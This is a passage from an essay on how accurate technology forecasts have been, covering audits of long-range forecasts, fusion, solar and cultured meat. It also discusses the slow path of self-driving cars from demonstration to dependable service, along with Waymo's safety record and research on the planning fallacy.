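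Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. Averaged over all the methods in her study, events happened about one year sooner than forecast. Taken at face value, these results mean that long-range forecasters don't generally predict dates that are too early, and that self-driving cars are an exception.

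### The forecasts with no error

Mullins could calculate a signed error only for events that had happened. Of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis, 236 had come true and 187, or 44%, had not. Those 187 count as failures in the success rate but are excluded from the average error.

Suppose that in 1990 ten forecasters each predict that a different invention will arrive in 2000, and an auditor checks all ten predictions in 2010.

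| Forecast | Year the event happens | True signed error | Error recorded in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1996 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 1998 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 1999 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 2001 | +1 | +1 |
| E | 2002 | +2 | +2 |
| F | 2004 | +4 | +4 |
| G | 2012 | +12 | none |
| H | 2015 | +15 | none |
| I | 2020 | +20 | none |
| J | 2025 | +25 | none |

The auditor finds three events early, three late and an average error of zero, and concludes that the forecasters had no bias. In fact, seven of the ten dates were too early, and the average error for all ten is +7.2 years.

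The auditor could have done better even in 2010. Inventions G to J were already ten years late, so the average error had to be at least +4 years. The median error is +3 years whether those four inventions arrive in 2012 or never, because the median depends only on the order of the errors.

The expert forecasts in Mullins, nearly all from the RAND survey, show the problem most clearly. Only 19 of the 58 forecast events had happened, and those came an average of 6.3 years sooner than forecast, which makes the experts look far too cautious. If the other 39 prove to be late by an average of just over three years, the average error across all 58 falls to zero. If they are each ten years late, the events come an average of 4.7 years later than forecast. Ten years is a modest assumption, because the RAND forecasts ran no later than 2000 and Mullins was writing in 2018.

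The RAND experts' unrealised forecasts included automatic diagnosis from medical symptoms, tax collection by computers with access to all business records, and a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests, which they expected between 1984 and 2000. Mullins's team last checked for such a machine in 2017, and their data records no error for this forecast. Present AI models can probably achieve that score, and if one first did so around 2025, the forecast was about 33 years too early.

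Counting only events that happened by 2018 also limits how late they can be. If a 1964 forecast put an event in 2000, the event could be recorded as up to 36 years early but no more than 18 years late.

Mullins also dropped twelve forecasts that were off by more than 23 years. Dropping them did not hide a tendency to forecast too early, because nine of the twelve events came sooner than forecast. Putting them back moves the average error from about −1.0 to −1.8 years. But five of the events had happened before anyone made the forecasts, which suggests that the team misread those forecasts. The RAND experts, for example, expected soldiers to have lightweight rocket weapons by 1984, but they presumably did not mean the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

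### Not every failure was a late invention

Some of the 187 unrealised forecasts were not about technology, so they shouldn't all be counted as late technologies. Only 128 of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team checked were about technology, and the rest were mostly figures for population, the economy, energy and the environment. Some of these can't usefully be called early or late. One was that the real price of food would rise 95% between 1970 and 2000, but it fell by more than half. Another, that coal would provide 22% of the world's energy supply in 2000, went unrealised because coal's share was higher than that in both years for which the team had data.

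A technology forecast can fail because progress is faster than expected. In 1975 NASA's forecasters expected that by 2000 a set of missions would need to transmit at least 30% less data than in 1974. The Terra satellite, launched in 1999, sent 194 gigabytes a day, while the whole Skylab programme of the 1970s sent about 5 gigabytes.

The realised forecasts have a similar problem, because the team usually dated them to the year when a figure first reached the forecast level. A 1977 study forecast that half of the world's oil would go to transport and petrochemicals in 2000. At least half did, but the share had first reached 50% in 1981, so the team recorded the forecast as a failure with an error of −19 years. Open Philanthropy cites counterintuitive judgements of this kind and advises against drawing major conclusions from the team's study.

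If we ignore the unrealised forecasts, about half of the forecasts in Mullins's study were too early. If we count all the unrealised ones as too early, and assume that the realised ones split evenly, the share rises to 72%. The true figure must be between the two, and is probably nearer the top of that range for inventions than for prices and populations. Fye and colleagues' even split presumably has the same weakness, since Mullins modelled her study on theirs. These two studies therefore don't show that technology forecasts are unbiased, but they make it hard to argue that nearly all of them are too early. Mullins's records are public, so somebody could rescore the technology forecasts alone and count the unrealised ones as too early.

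### Did the forecasters beat a guess?

Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method was more accurate than an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. She assumed that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years and that the horizon was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 36 years. For a horizon of *t* years, the 30% rule gives a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years, so a guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. The average over all 36 horizons is about 21%.

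Expert forecasts, however, succeeded only 16% of the time. Mullins could still say that they beat guessing because her test assumed each method was at least as good as a guess unless its results were improbably bad, and ten successes in 58 weren't bad enough. But failing to show that the experts were worse than a guess is not evidence that they were better. A student who answered one of eight four-option questions correctly would pass the same test.

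(An appendix to the study gives the experts nine successes in 61 and puts the chance of a result that poor at 4%, which would make them significantly worse than guessing. From those counts the chance is actually about 15%.)

Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, and those based on models 38%. The 21% benchmark for chance is too low for this sample, in which every forecast looked at least ten years ahead. Averaging the same formula over horizons of 10 to 36 years gives 25%. Trend and model forecasts still beat that benchmark, but the 31% success rate of scenario exercises is no longer clearly better than chance.

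The formula also casts doubt on the finding that accuracy didn't fall with the horizon. At a ten-year horizon, a guess succeeds 12% of the time, while Mullins's forecasters were right 34% of the time. Beyond twenty years, the windows are so wide that a guess succeeds about 31% of the time, and the forecasters were right 37% of the time. Relative to guessing, they did far better at ten years than beyond twenty. Open Philanthropy found this model of guessing unconvincing, and the 59-year span is arbitrary, but the accuracy figures need some correction for the wider windows.

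Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's data don't support the finding about experts, because only a third of the expert forecasts had come true, compared with two thirds of those from quantitative trends. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 survey, so the low rate may reflect that survey more than experts in general.

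### Computers and everything else

The audits agree much more about which technologies are easy to forecast. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't explain why. The average scores in Kott and Perconti's study follow the same pattern.

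| Military technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The three information categories had an average score of 0.87, and the four physical ones averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, forecasters were right about 36 of 38 information technologies and 30 of 43 physical ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 times.

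Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years, and these trends continued, partly because cheaper equipment let more people experiment with it. Forecasters only had to assume that the trends would continue, but they had no similar trend to extend for human hibernation.

This doesn't mean that forecasts involving computers are generally reliable. Self-driving cars depend on computing, but people who forecast them were predicting that a machine would cope with real streets. Kott and Perconti also required only a qualified, saleable or experimental system, which is easier to achieve than a dependable service in ten cities.

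### Cultured meat, fusion and solar power

Forecasts about a particular technology can err mostly in one direction. Dullaghan's *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* collects 273 predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, many of them made by companies in the business. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when it would be on the market had come due. Ten were right and 80 were wrong, and all 80 had expected more cultured meat on sale than there was.

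That is a very poor record, but it may exaggerate the bias. Most of the predictions in the collection had not yet come due, and those that had were the ones with the earliest dates, which are probably the most optimistic. The pandemic may also have delayed some launches. In Mullins's study, the unrealised forecasts made the forecasters look less optimistic than they were, whereas here the open ones may make them look more optimistic than they were.

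Later forecasters may have overcorrected. In 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities forecast only limited production of cultured meat through 2050. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found the method sound but the result limited and misleading, partly because it left out luxury products. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, which summarises two outside evaluations, mentions a small group of forecasters and an error in units that probably lowered the estimates. Nobody will be able to score the forecast for a long time.

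Nuclear fusion has been late for much longer. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that a way to release fusion energy under control would be found within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory experiment produced, for the first time, more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel target. Measured against that milestone, the forecast's signed error is about +47 years. If the forecast is instead taken to mean a fusion power station, it was still unfulfilled in 2025, 50 years after its target date.

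Fusion's defenders fairly point out that many of the forecast dates depended on funding that never came. A 1976 US government plan set out several schedules, with a demonstration reactor around 1990 under the largest budget and none under the smallest. Actual spending fell below even the smallest budget. Not everyone was optimistic. In 1977 an international energy workshop forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and Mullins's team gave that forecast an error of zero.

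Forecasts of solar power costs, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

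At the average projected decline of 2.6% a year, costs would have taken until about 2072 to reach their actual 2020 level, so the projection was roughly 52 years too late. Even a projection of 6% a year would have been about 16 years too late. Individual experts did no better than the models. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of forecast of energy costs in 2019 and found that nearly all had underestimated progress, with experts' forecasts further off than simple statistical ones. The International Energy Agency, whose outlooks many governments use, also repeatedly projected much slower growth in solar installations than occurred.

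One difference between solar power and fusion is the number of units built. Manufacturers have made billions of solar cells, and the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of total production. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89%. Suppose fusion engineers learned just as much from each doubling but completed one large reactor every fifteen years. Forty-five years after finishing the first, they would have four reactors, which is two doublings, and costs would have fallen by only 36%.

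The number of units can't be the whole explanation. Robotaxis are small, nearly identical and number in the thousands, and they share software that engineers improve with data from the whole fleet, yet they came late. Cultured meat is hard to classify, because the product is small but producers hope to grow it in very large vessels. A more important difference may be that solar panels already worked. The projections for 2010 to 2020 were for the price of a product already on sale, while Bhabha and the meat companies were predicting that something would work, or be fit to sell, for the first time. That would also fit the self-driving record, since Waymo met its forecast of five new cities ten months early once it had a working service to copy.

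This is only a plausible reading of a few cases, all famous because the forecasts were so wrong. The cases also show that forecasters can get a predictable technology wrong. Solar costs had fallen steadily for decades before 2010, much as computing costs had before 1967, but the people who built the models assumed the decline would slow.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, observed that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This observation, now called Amara's law, could explain both why forecasters expected driverless cars too early and why they expected solar power to grow more slowly than it did.

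Forecasts will be too high at first and too low later if people expect steady growth and the technology keeps growing exponentially. Suppose forecasters expect a new product to gain 100,000 users a year, but it starts with 1,000 and doubles every year. After five years they expect 500,000 users and there are 32,000. After ten years the forecast is about right. After twelve they expect 1.2 million and there are 4.1 million. But if growth stops after eight years, at 256,000 users, the forecast stays too high permanently.

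If the law applied to dates, signed errors would be mostly positive at short horizons and negative at long ones. Mullins plotted error against horizon and found the points scattered evenly around zero, with no trend. This is a weak test because the plot leaves out unrealised forecasts and has no horizons under ten years. Kahn and Wiener's list is clearer evidence against the law, because more than half of their innovations failed to arrive within thirty-three years, which is a long run by most standards.

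Amara was talking about effects, however, which none of the audits measured. Albright's judges rated highly the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, but they were assessing whether it came true, not whether Kahn and Wiener had understood how much it would change. The audits also omit technologies that no forecaster listed, which would be the worst long-run underestimates.

Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, fits some cases better than others. Solar power fits the second half of the law, and driverless cars fit the first half so far. Fusion has disappointed people in both the short run and the long run. The law probably sounds truer than it is because people quote it about technologies that eventually succeeded, and not about those that haven't, such as human hibernation.

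## Why does a working demonstration lead so slowly to a dependable product?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he got an early ride in one of Google's cars "in 2014 or something like that". The car drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. The public got its first driverless rides about six years later, and only in Phoenix. The wait may have been nearer three years, because he also places the ride around the time he joined Tesla. He said in the interview that demonstrations no longer impress him.

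A passenger can't learn much about a self-driving car's reliability from one ride. A car that completes 99% of its rides without a mistake and one that completes 99.9999% will both almost always give a perfect ride, so a passenger who has one has almost no reason to think he is in the better car. Even a car that fails on half its rides will impress half its passengers. Someone who took a hundred rides in the 99% car would still have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes. But at half a million rides a week, roughly Waymo's present volume, a 1% failure rate means 5,000 failures a week.

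A demonstration is a biased sample of the conditions a product will face. When a company demonstrates a self-driving car, it chooses the route, the hour and the weather, usually has an engineer ready to take over, and runs the car for only an hour or so. In a taxi service, the customers choose where and when to go, and some will want to cross town in heavy rain while crowds are leaving a football match.

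### Munich to Odense, 1995

In November 1995 a Mercedes saloon called VaMP drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, mostly by itself. Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich had equipped it with cameras and computers as part of PROMETHEUS, a European research programme. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, reports that the car drove itself for more than 1,600 km, about 95% of the distance on which the team tried automatic driving, at up to nearly 180 km/h. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, on Dyna-Vision's website about the group's work, it drove five stretches of more than 100 km without interruption, the longest about 160 km, and very rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the centre of the lane.

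The car needed a computer operator in the back and a safety driver who was "always in charge", according to Dyna-Vision's *Sedan car VaMP 1993*. It made more than 400 lane changes, but only when the safety driver set the indicator, because the computers did not monitor the road behind on this trip. At top speed he also had to watch for distant obstacles.

The usually cited average of about 9 km between resets implies roughly 180 separate stretches. The five long stretches covered at least 560 km, so the others averaged 6 km at most. Many of the short ones were at roadworks, where German road crews paint yellow lines that overrule the white ones. VaMP's black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the two, so the system quit, then quit again after an automatic reset, and the safety driver had to drive through.

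In 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University drove more than 5,000 km across the United States. A computer steered for about 98% of the distance, though a human worked the pedals. Someone following the news that year could reasonably have thought that motorway driving was nearly solved.

In *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*, Dickmanns (2002) estimated that coping with complex scenes in difficult light and weather would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which he did not expect before about 2010. Even in the mid-1990s, after a tenfold gain in computing power, the vision system had not recognised other vehicles reliably enough in varied light and weather to go on sale. His 2010 date was sensible, but it covered only the computing power. Google's self-driving car project was under way by then, and it needed another ten years to open a driverless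 service.

### Nines of reliability

Karpathy explains the gap as a "march of nines". A nine of reliability is one tenfold cut in the failure rate, as from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. He thinks that each nine takes about the same amount of work. If each takes *T* years, the time needed to reach a failure rate *p* is

*T* × log₁₀(1/*p*).

Suppose a product needs to succeed 99.9999% of the time, or six nines, and each nine takes two years to achieve. The engineers reach 90% after two years and 99% after four. At that point they have done a third of the work and need another eight years. But anyone who extrapolates from the success rate will expect them to finish within three months, because they gained nine percentage points in the last two years and have less than one left to gain.

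How long a nine has taken depends heavily on what counts as a failure. One measure is the disengagement, when the test driver or the system itself switches the automation off. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 63 disengagements for Waymo in 2.3 million miles in 2021, or one every 36,908 miles. That is some 6,600 times VaMP's 9 km (about 5.6 miles) 26 years earlier, a gain of 3.8 nines at an average of about seven years each.

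Progress looks much slower if we count the stops where Waymo's remote staff helped a car. In California, these happened about once every 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's figures. Compared with VaMP, that is a gain of only 1.6 nines in 31 years, or about twenty years per nine. Karpathy's estimate is much faster, at two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, though he was plainly guessing.

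These failures differ somewhat in kind. VaMP's 9 km counts every reset, including the more than half that the system handled without a human. Excluding those would at least double the distance but add only about half a year to the seven-year average. VaMP drove on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or crossings, while Waymo drove mostly in cities. California asked companies to report only the disengagements that involved a technical failure or a safety concern, and companies had some discretion in deciding which did. A Waymo that stops to request advice in 2026 may be working as designed.

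The averages also combine years when a few university groups worked on the problem with years when companies spent billions on it, so they are a poor guide to how long the next nine will take. Waymo's yearly figures are not much help either. Its distance per disengagement rose by 23% from 2020 to 2021, a rate at which each nine would take eleven years, but there were only 21 disengagements in 2020, and chance alone could easily produce a change of that size.

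### The long tail

Engineers usually say the later nines of reliability come slowly because of the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A simple model shows how the long tail could slow progress.

Number the types of road situation from the commonest (*k* = 1) to the rarest, and let the frequency of type *k* be proportional to *k*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. A larger *a* means that rare types are rarer still. Now suppose that engineers have taught the car to handle the *K* commonest types perfectly and none of the others. The remaining failures come from every type beyond *K*, and together they are roughly proportional to

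∫ *x*^(−*a*) d*x* from *K* to infinity = *K*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1).

To cut this to a tenth, the engineers must multiply *K* by 10^(1/(*a*−1)). They need 10 times as many types when *a* is 2, and 100 times as many when *a* is 1.5.

| Situations the car still fails in | Types handled if *a* = 2 | Types handled if *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 59 |
| 1% | 61 | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 610 | 590,000 |
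| 0.01% | 6,100 | 59 million |

Finding the rare types is harder still. Engineers have to encounter or imagine a situation before they can prepare for it. When *a* is 2 and the list of types grows tenfold, the rarest type on it becomes 100 times rarer, so a car has to drive about 100 times as far to encounter it once. When *a* is 1.5, each additional nine takes 1,000 times as much driving.

This is a more pessimistic account than Karpathy's, because each nine takes 10 or 100 times as much work as the one before. The two agree if the team's tools and data improve as fast as the problem grows, or if the tail is thinner than the model assumes. For example, if each type were half as common as the one before it, every nine would require the same number of new types, between three and four.

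The model is only an illustration, and the values of *a* are arbitrary. Its weakest assumption is that engineers deal with situations one type at a time. A system that has learned from examples how to go around obstacles in general may cope with a sofa in the road even if it has never seen one, so a single improvement could deal with thousands of types at once. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, made a similar point to Karpathy, suggesting that newer AI models have enough common sense to understand somebody waving traffic down the road without special training. Karpathy was not sure how much they could handle without such training. Thirteen months later Waymo issued a recall over manual traffic control, including police officers' hand signals, so at least one large company still had to work specifically on that problem.

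Roadworks are common, but almost every site has its own layout, so they could count as one type of case or thousands, depending on how well the system generalises. They defeated VaMP in 1995. Waymo's cars can tell yellow lane markings from white ones, but Waymo still had to stop driving on freeways twice in 2026 because of closed lanes and construction zones.

Other factors could also affect how quickly a self-driving car becomes dependable. Engineers can work on the most dangerous situations first instead of the most common. A company can avoid whole groups of situations by not operating in snow, and a car that detects when it can't interpret a situation can stop and ask for help. But a change that fixes one situation may worsen the car's handling of another, and new situations keep arising on the streets.

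### How many miles would prove it safe?

A company that thinks it has enough nines still has to show it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by RAND, worked out how much driving that would take. If the chance of a death is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers have to drive so far that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

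*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

Motor vehicle crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the formula gives about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. In 2016, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

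By the same formula, one perfect ride like Karpathy's lets a passenger be 95% confident only that the car succeeds on more than 5% of trips.

Injury rates are much easier to test than death rates because injuries happen more often. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 3.9 million miles without one. A single death during the test would raise the mileage required for the death rate from 275 million to about 435 million. Engineers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

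Safety engineers still argue about what the calculation means. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had explored the limits of such calculations. But the paper's practical lesson has held up well. No company could have demonstrated a good record on deaths before it opened a service. It had to rely on other evidence at first, such as simulation and closed-track tests, and then collect the miles while carrying passengers. A careful company will begin with few cars and easy streets, which is another reason a large service comes so long after the first one.

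### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has now done roughly the amount of driving that RAND described. Early in 2023, it announced its first million driverless miles, with two collisions of the kind people report to the police. Waymo (2023) suggested comparing only these crashes with human ones as one possible benchmark, because records of human crashes omit many minor collisions. Nationally, about 3.3 vehicles are in a police-reported crash per million miles driven, so two was a lower rate, but the difference could easily have been luck. By the end of October 2023, the total was 7.14 million miles, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

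Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million about a week into July. Even so, Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates separately. At the national rate for human drivers, only about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so a single death, even one caused by another driver, would leave the comparison inconclusive.

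The evidence is very strong for less severe outcomes. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. They were also in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than expected from human drivers. The reductions vary a lot between types of crash.

| Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
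|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Presumably other drivers often run into the back of a Waymo, but the counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show who hit whom.

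The comparison depends on how the human crash rate is estimated. Waymo's researchers use police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also assume that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raise the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

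The weighting by place matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles is similar there and in Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Much of the 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore reflects the high benchmark rate for human drivers there. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile than the average for human driving on those streets, but not necessarily fewer than a sober, attentive driver would have.

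An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its researchers reviewed crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the Austin sample was small. Judging which crashes a person would report is somewhat subjective, and the researchers kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered.

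The pattern by crash type is probably real as well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) introduced a breakdown into eleven types at 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check that needs only crash data, because if intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, their share of the total must also fall. Both approaches indicate a larger-than-average reduction at intersections.

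So these cars are well past the demonstration stage in avoiding injuries, which matters most. But a dependable taxi has to do other things too. A Waymo that stops at a dark traffic light and waits for advice may not hurt anyone, and it doesn't appear in these tables unless something hits it.

### The tenfold growth after a demonstration

Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at Waymo, said in a guest lecture at MIT that the first 90% of the technology took only 10% of the time, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*. To turn a demonstration into a product, he said, a company then needs ten times as many people and ten times the technical capability, sensor capability, and system quality, including the quality of its testing.

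These are round numbers, and Arnoud was adapting a programmers' joke about projects that always run late. He also couldn't have known what share of the total time the first part had taken, because Waymo had not finished. But his list is useful because most of it has little to do with invention. A team that grows tenfold, for example, has to find new ways of working together, which takes time away from the car.

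Much of the effort went into testing. Waymo simulated 2.5 billion miles of driving in 2017, with the equivalent of 25,000 virtual cars. Engineers replayed recorded drives with each new version of the software and made changes such as adding a car or altering somebody's speed. They also staged rare situations in a mock city on a 90-acre site at a former air force base. Creating rare events is a sensible way to deal with the long tail, because the team does not have to wait for them to happen. However, this works only for events that somebody has recorded or imagined, and simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

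Arnoud named bad weather and dense city centres such as San Francisco as the next steps. Waymo opened its San Francisco service in 2022. Snow has taken longer, and Waymo's safety figures come from driving with little or no snow.

A service also needs things that no test of the car's driving would reveal. VaMP's experimental vision system cost more than the car that carried it. Karpathy thinks Waymo's cars are still uneconomical because of what the company spends on vehicles, upkeep and remote staff. Someone has to insure the cars and decide who pays after a crash, and each new city needs places to charge and clean them. The public also has to tolerate the cars, and some people have disabled Waymos by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet.

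A forecaster who has just had a perfect ride in a self-driving car can easily leave out all of this work. None of it is especially hard compared with getting a car to recognize its surroundings, but much of it starts only when the car is nearly ready.

### Was it regulation or the pandemic?

Regulation and the pandemic both slowed driverless cars, and some people blame them for the delay instead of the difficulty of the problem. In 1992 Dickmanns's group could test an earlier vehicle on public roads only because it had a military number plate and needed no civilian permit. By 2002 nobody had settled who would be liable for a driverless car's mistakes, and Dickmanns gives this as the reason carmakers turned to systems that assist a human driver. But he also thought the technology was not ready, so an early change in the law would probably not have produced robotaxis in the 1990s.

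The pandemic came too late to explain the first missed dates, since Elon Musk's 2017 date and General Motors' 2019 date had both passed before it began. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, about seven months into the pandemic and about three years later than Sergey Brin's forecast implied. Even if the company had done nothing in those seven months, the pandemic would account for less than a fifth of the delay. It may explain more of the delay in reaching ten cities, because a lost year of testing and hiring could have held up every later launch.

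Regulation is harder to separate from difficulty. Arizona already allowed driverless cars when Waymo began its paid service there in December 2018, but the company kept trained drivers in them for most of the next two years, though no rule required it. California banned the cars from freeways in November 2026 in response to their mistakes, and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulators have no authority.

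## Why do people misjudge how long their own work will take?

Self-driving cars are slow to perfect because they must handle many rare situations, but that doesn't explain why people expected them sooner. Psychologists have studied such expectations mostly with small jobs, such as essays and repairs, because they can compare the prediction with the result within weeks. Kahneman and Tversky observed in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as an article in 1979) that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. They called this the planning fallacy.

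Kahneman and Tversky blamed the inside view, in which people predict from the details of their own plan rather than from how long similar projects took. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent problems that each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. People judge such combinations badly. Planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little, because they start from the planned date and don't move far enough from it. Wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but Kahneman and Tversky said that people often make the error even when they are penalized for it.

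### Experiments with students

Kahneman and Tversky cited only one study of the planning fallacy, in which engineers underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea on psychology undergraduates in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They first telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Later groups predicted when they would finish other tasks, such as writing essays or fixing a bicycle.

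| Job | Predicted days (average) | Actual days (average) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other jobs planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The averages leave out unfinished jobs. Four of the 37 theses were still unfinished when the records ended two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

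The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it could. That date was 48.6 days away on average, and only 49% of them met it, which is about the share that should meet a median estimate. Their predictions were still informative, since students who predicted later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

The students believed their own predictions. Those with school work planned for the coming week were 74% sure that they would finish on time, which was twice the percentage who did. Telling some of them that researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look efficient. Outside deadlines had more influence on when they finished than on when they expected to finish. Students with a deadline had an average of 12.9 days until it, expected to finish in 5.9 and took 11.0. Four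 fifths of them met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted.

For the computer tutorial, Buehler and colleagues divided 123 students into three groups. The students in the table above only made a prediction. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, but their predictions were just as optimistic. The third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described a plausible way for that to happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time.

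This removed the bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate, off by an average of 1.9 days compared with 1.8 in the group that simply predicted. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled those of students who were still too optimistic. This cancelling would help a manager adding up a hundred such predictions, but might not help someone relying on a single one.

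### Plans, memories and missing steps

Buehler and colleagues think people concentrate on their plans and disregard obstacles and past experience. When students thought aloud, 71% of their remarks were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. Students also tended to attribute earlier delays to causes that were temporary or specific to one project, which gave them a reason not to expect similar delays again.

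This evidence has weaknesses. Students who mentioned the past were not significantly more likely to finish on time. In the tutorial experiment, the group that made realistic predictions had also written out a slower scenario, and Buehler and colleagues concede that imagining this scenario could have made the predictions realistic without any reference to the past.

Other students predicted when someone else would finish the tutorial. These observers expected it to take 8.5 days, while the people doing it had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Observers who had seen the other person's past record often mentioned it. But those who had seen only the person's plans still predicted 8.0 days, so most of the observers' caution must have come from something else.

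Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people do base predictions on past tasks but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. Two experiments by Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, support this idea. People made similar errors about past and future durations, and the underestimation disappeared when a task was new to them. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) gave people real times before they predicted. Students counting paper or writing essays saw how long a similar task had taken them, and visitors to places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades saw other people's average. Roy and colleagues report that predictions became more accurate in all three experiments, as we'd expect if faulty memory caused the errors. But seeing a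 number just before predicting may also shift the prediction toward that number without correcting anyone's memory.

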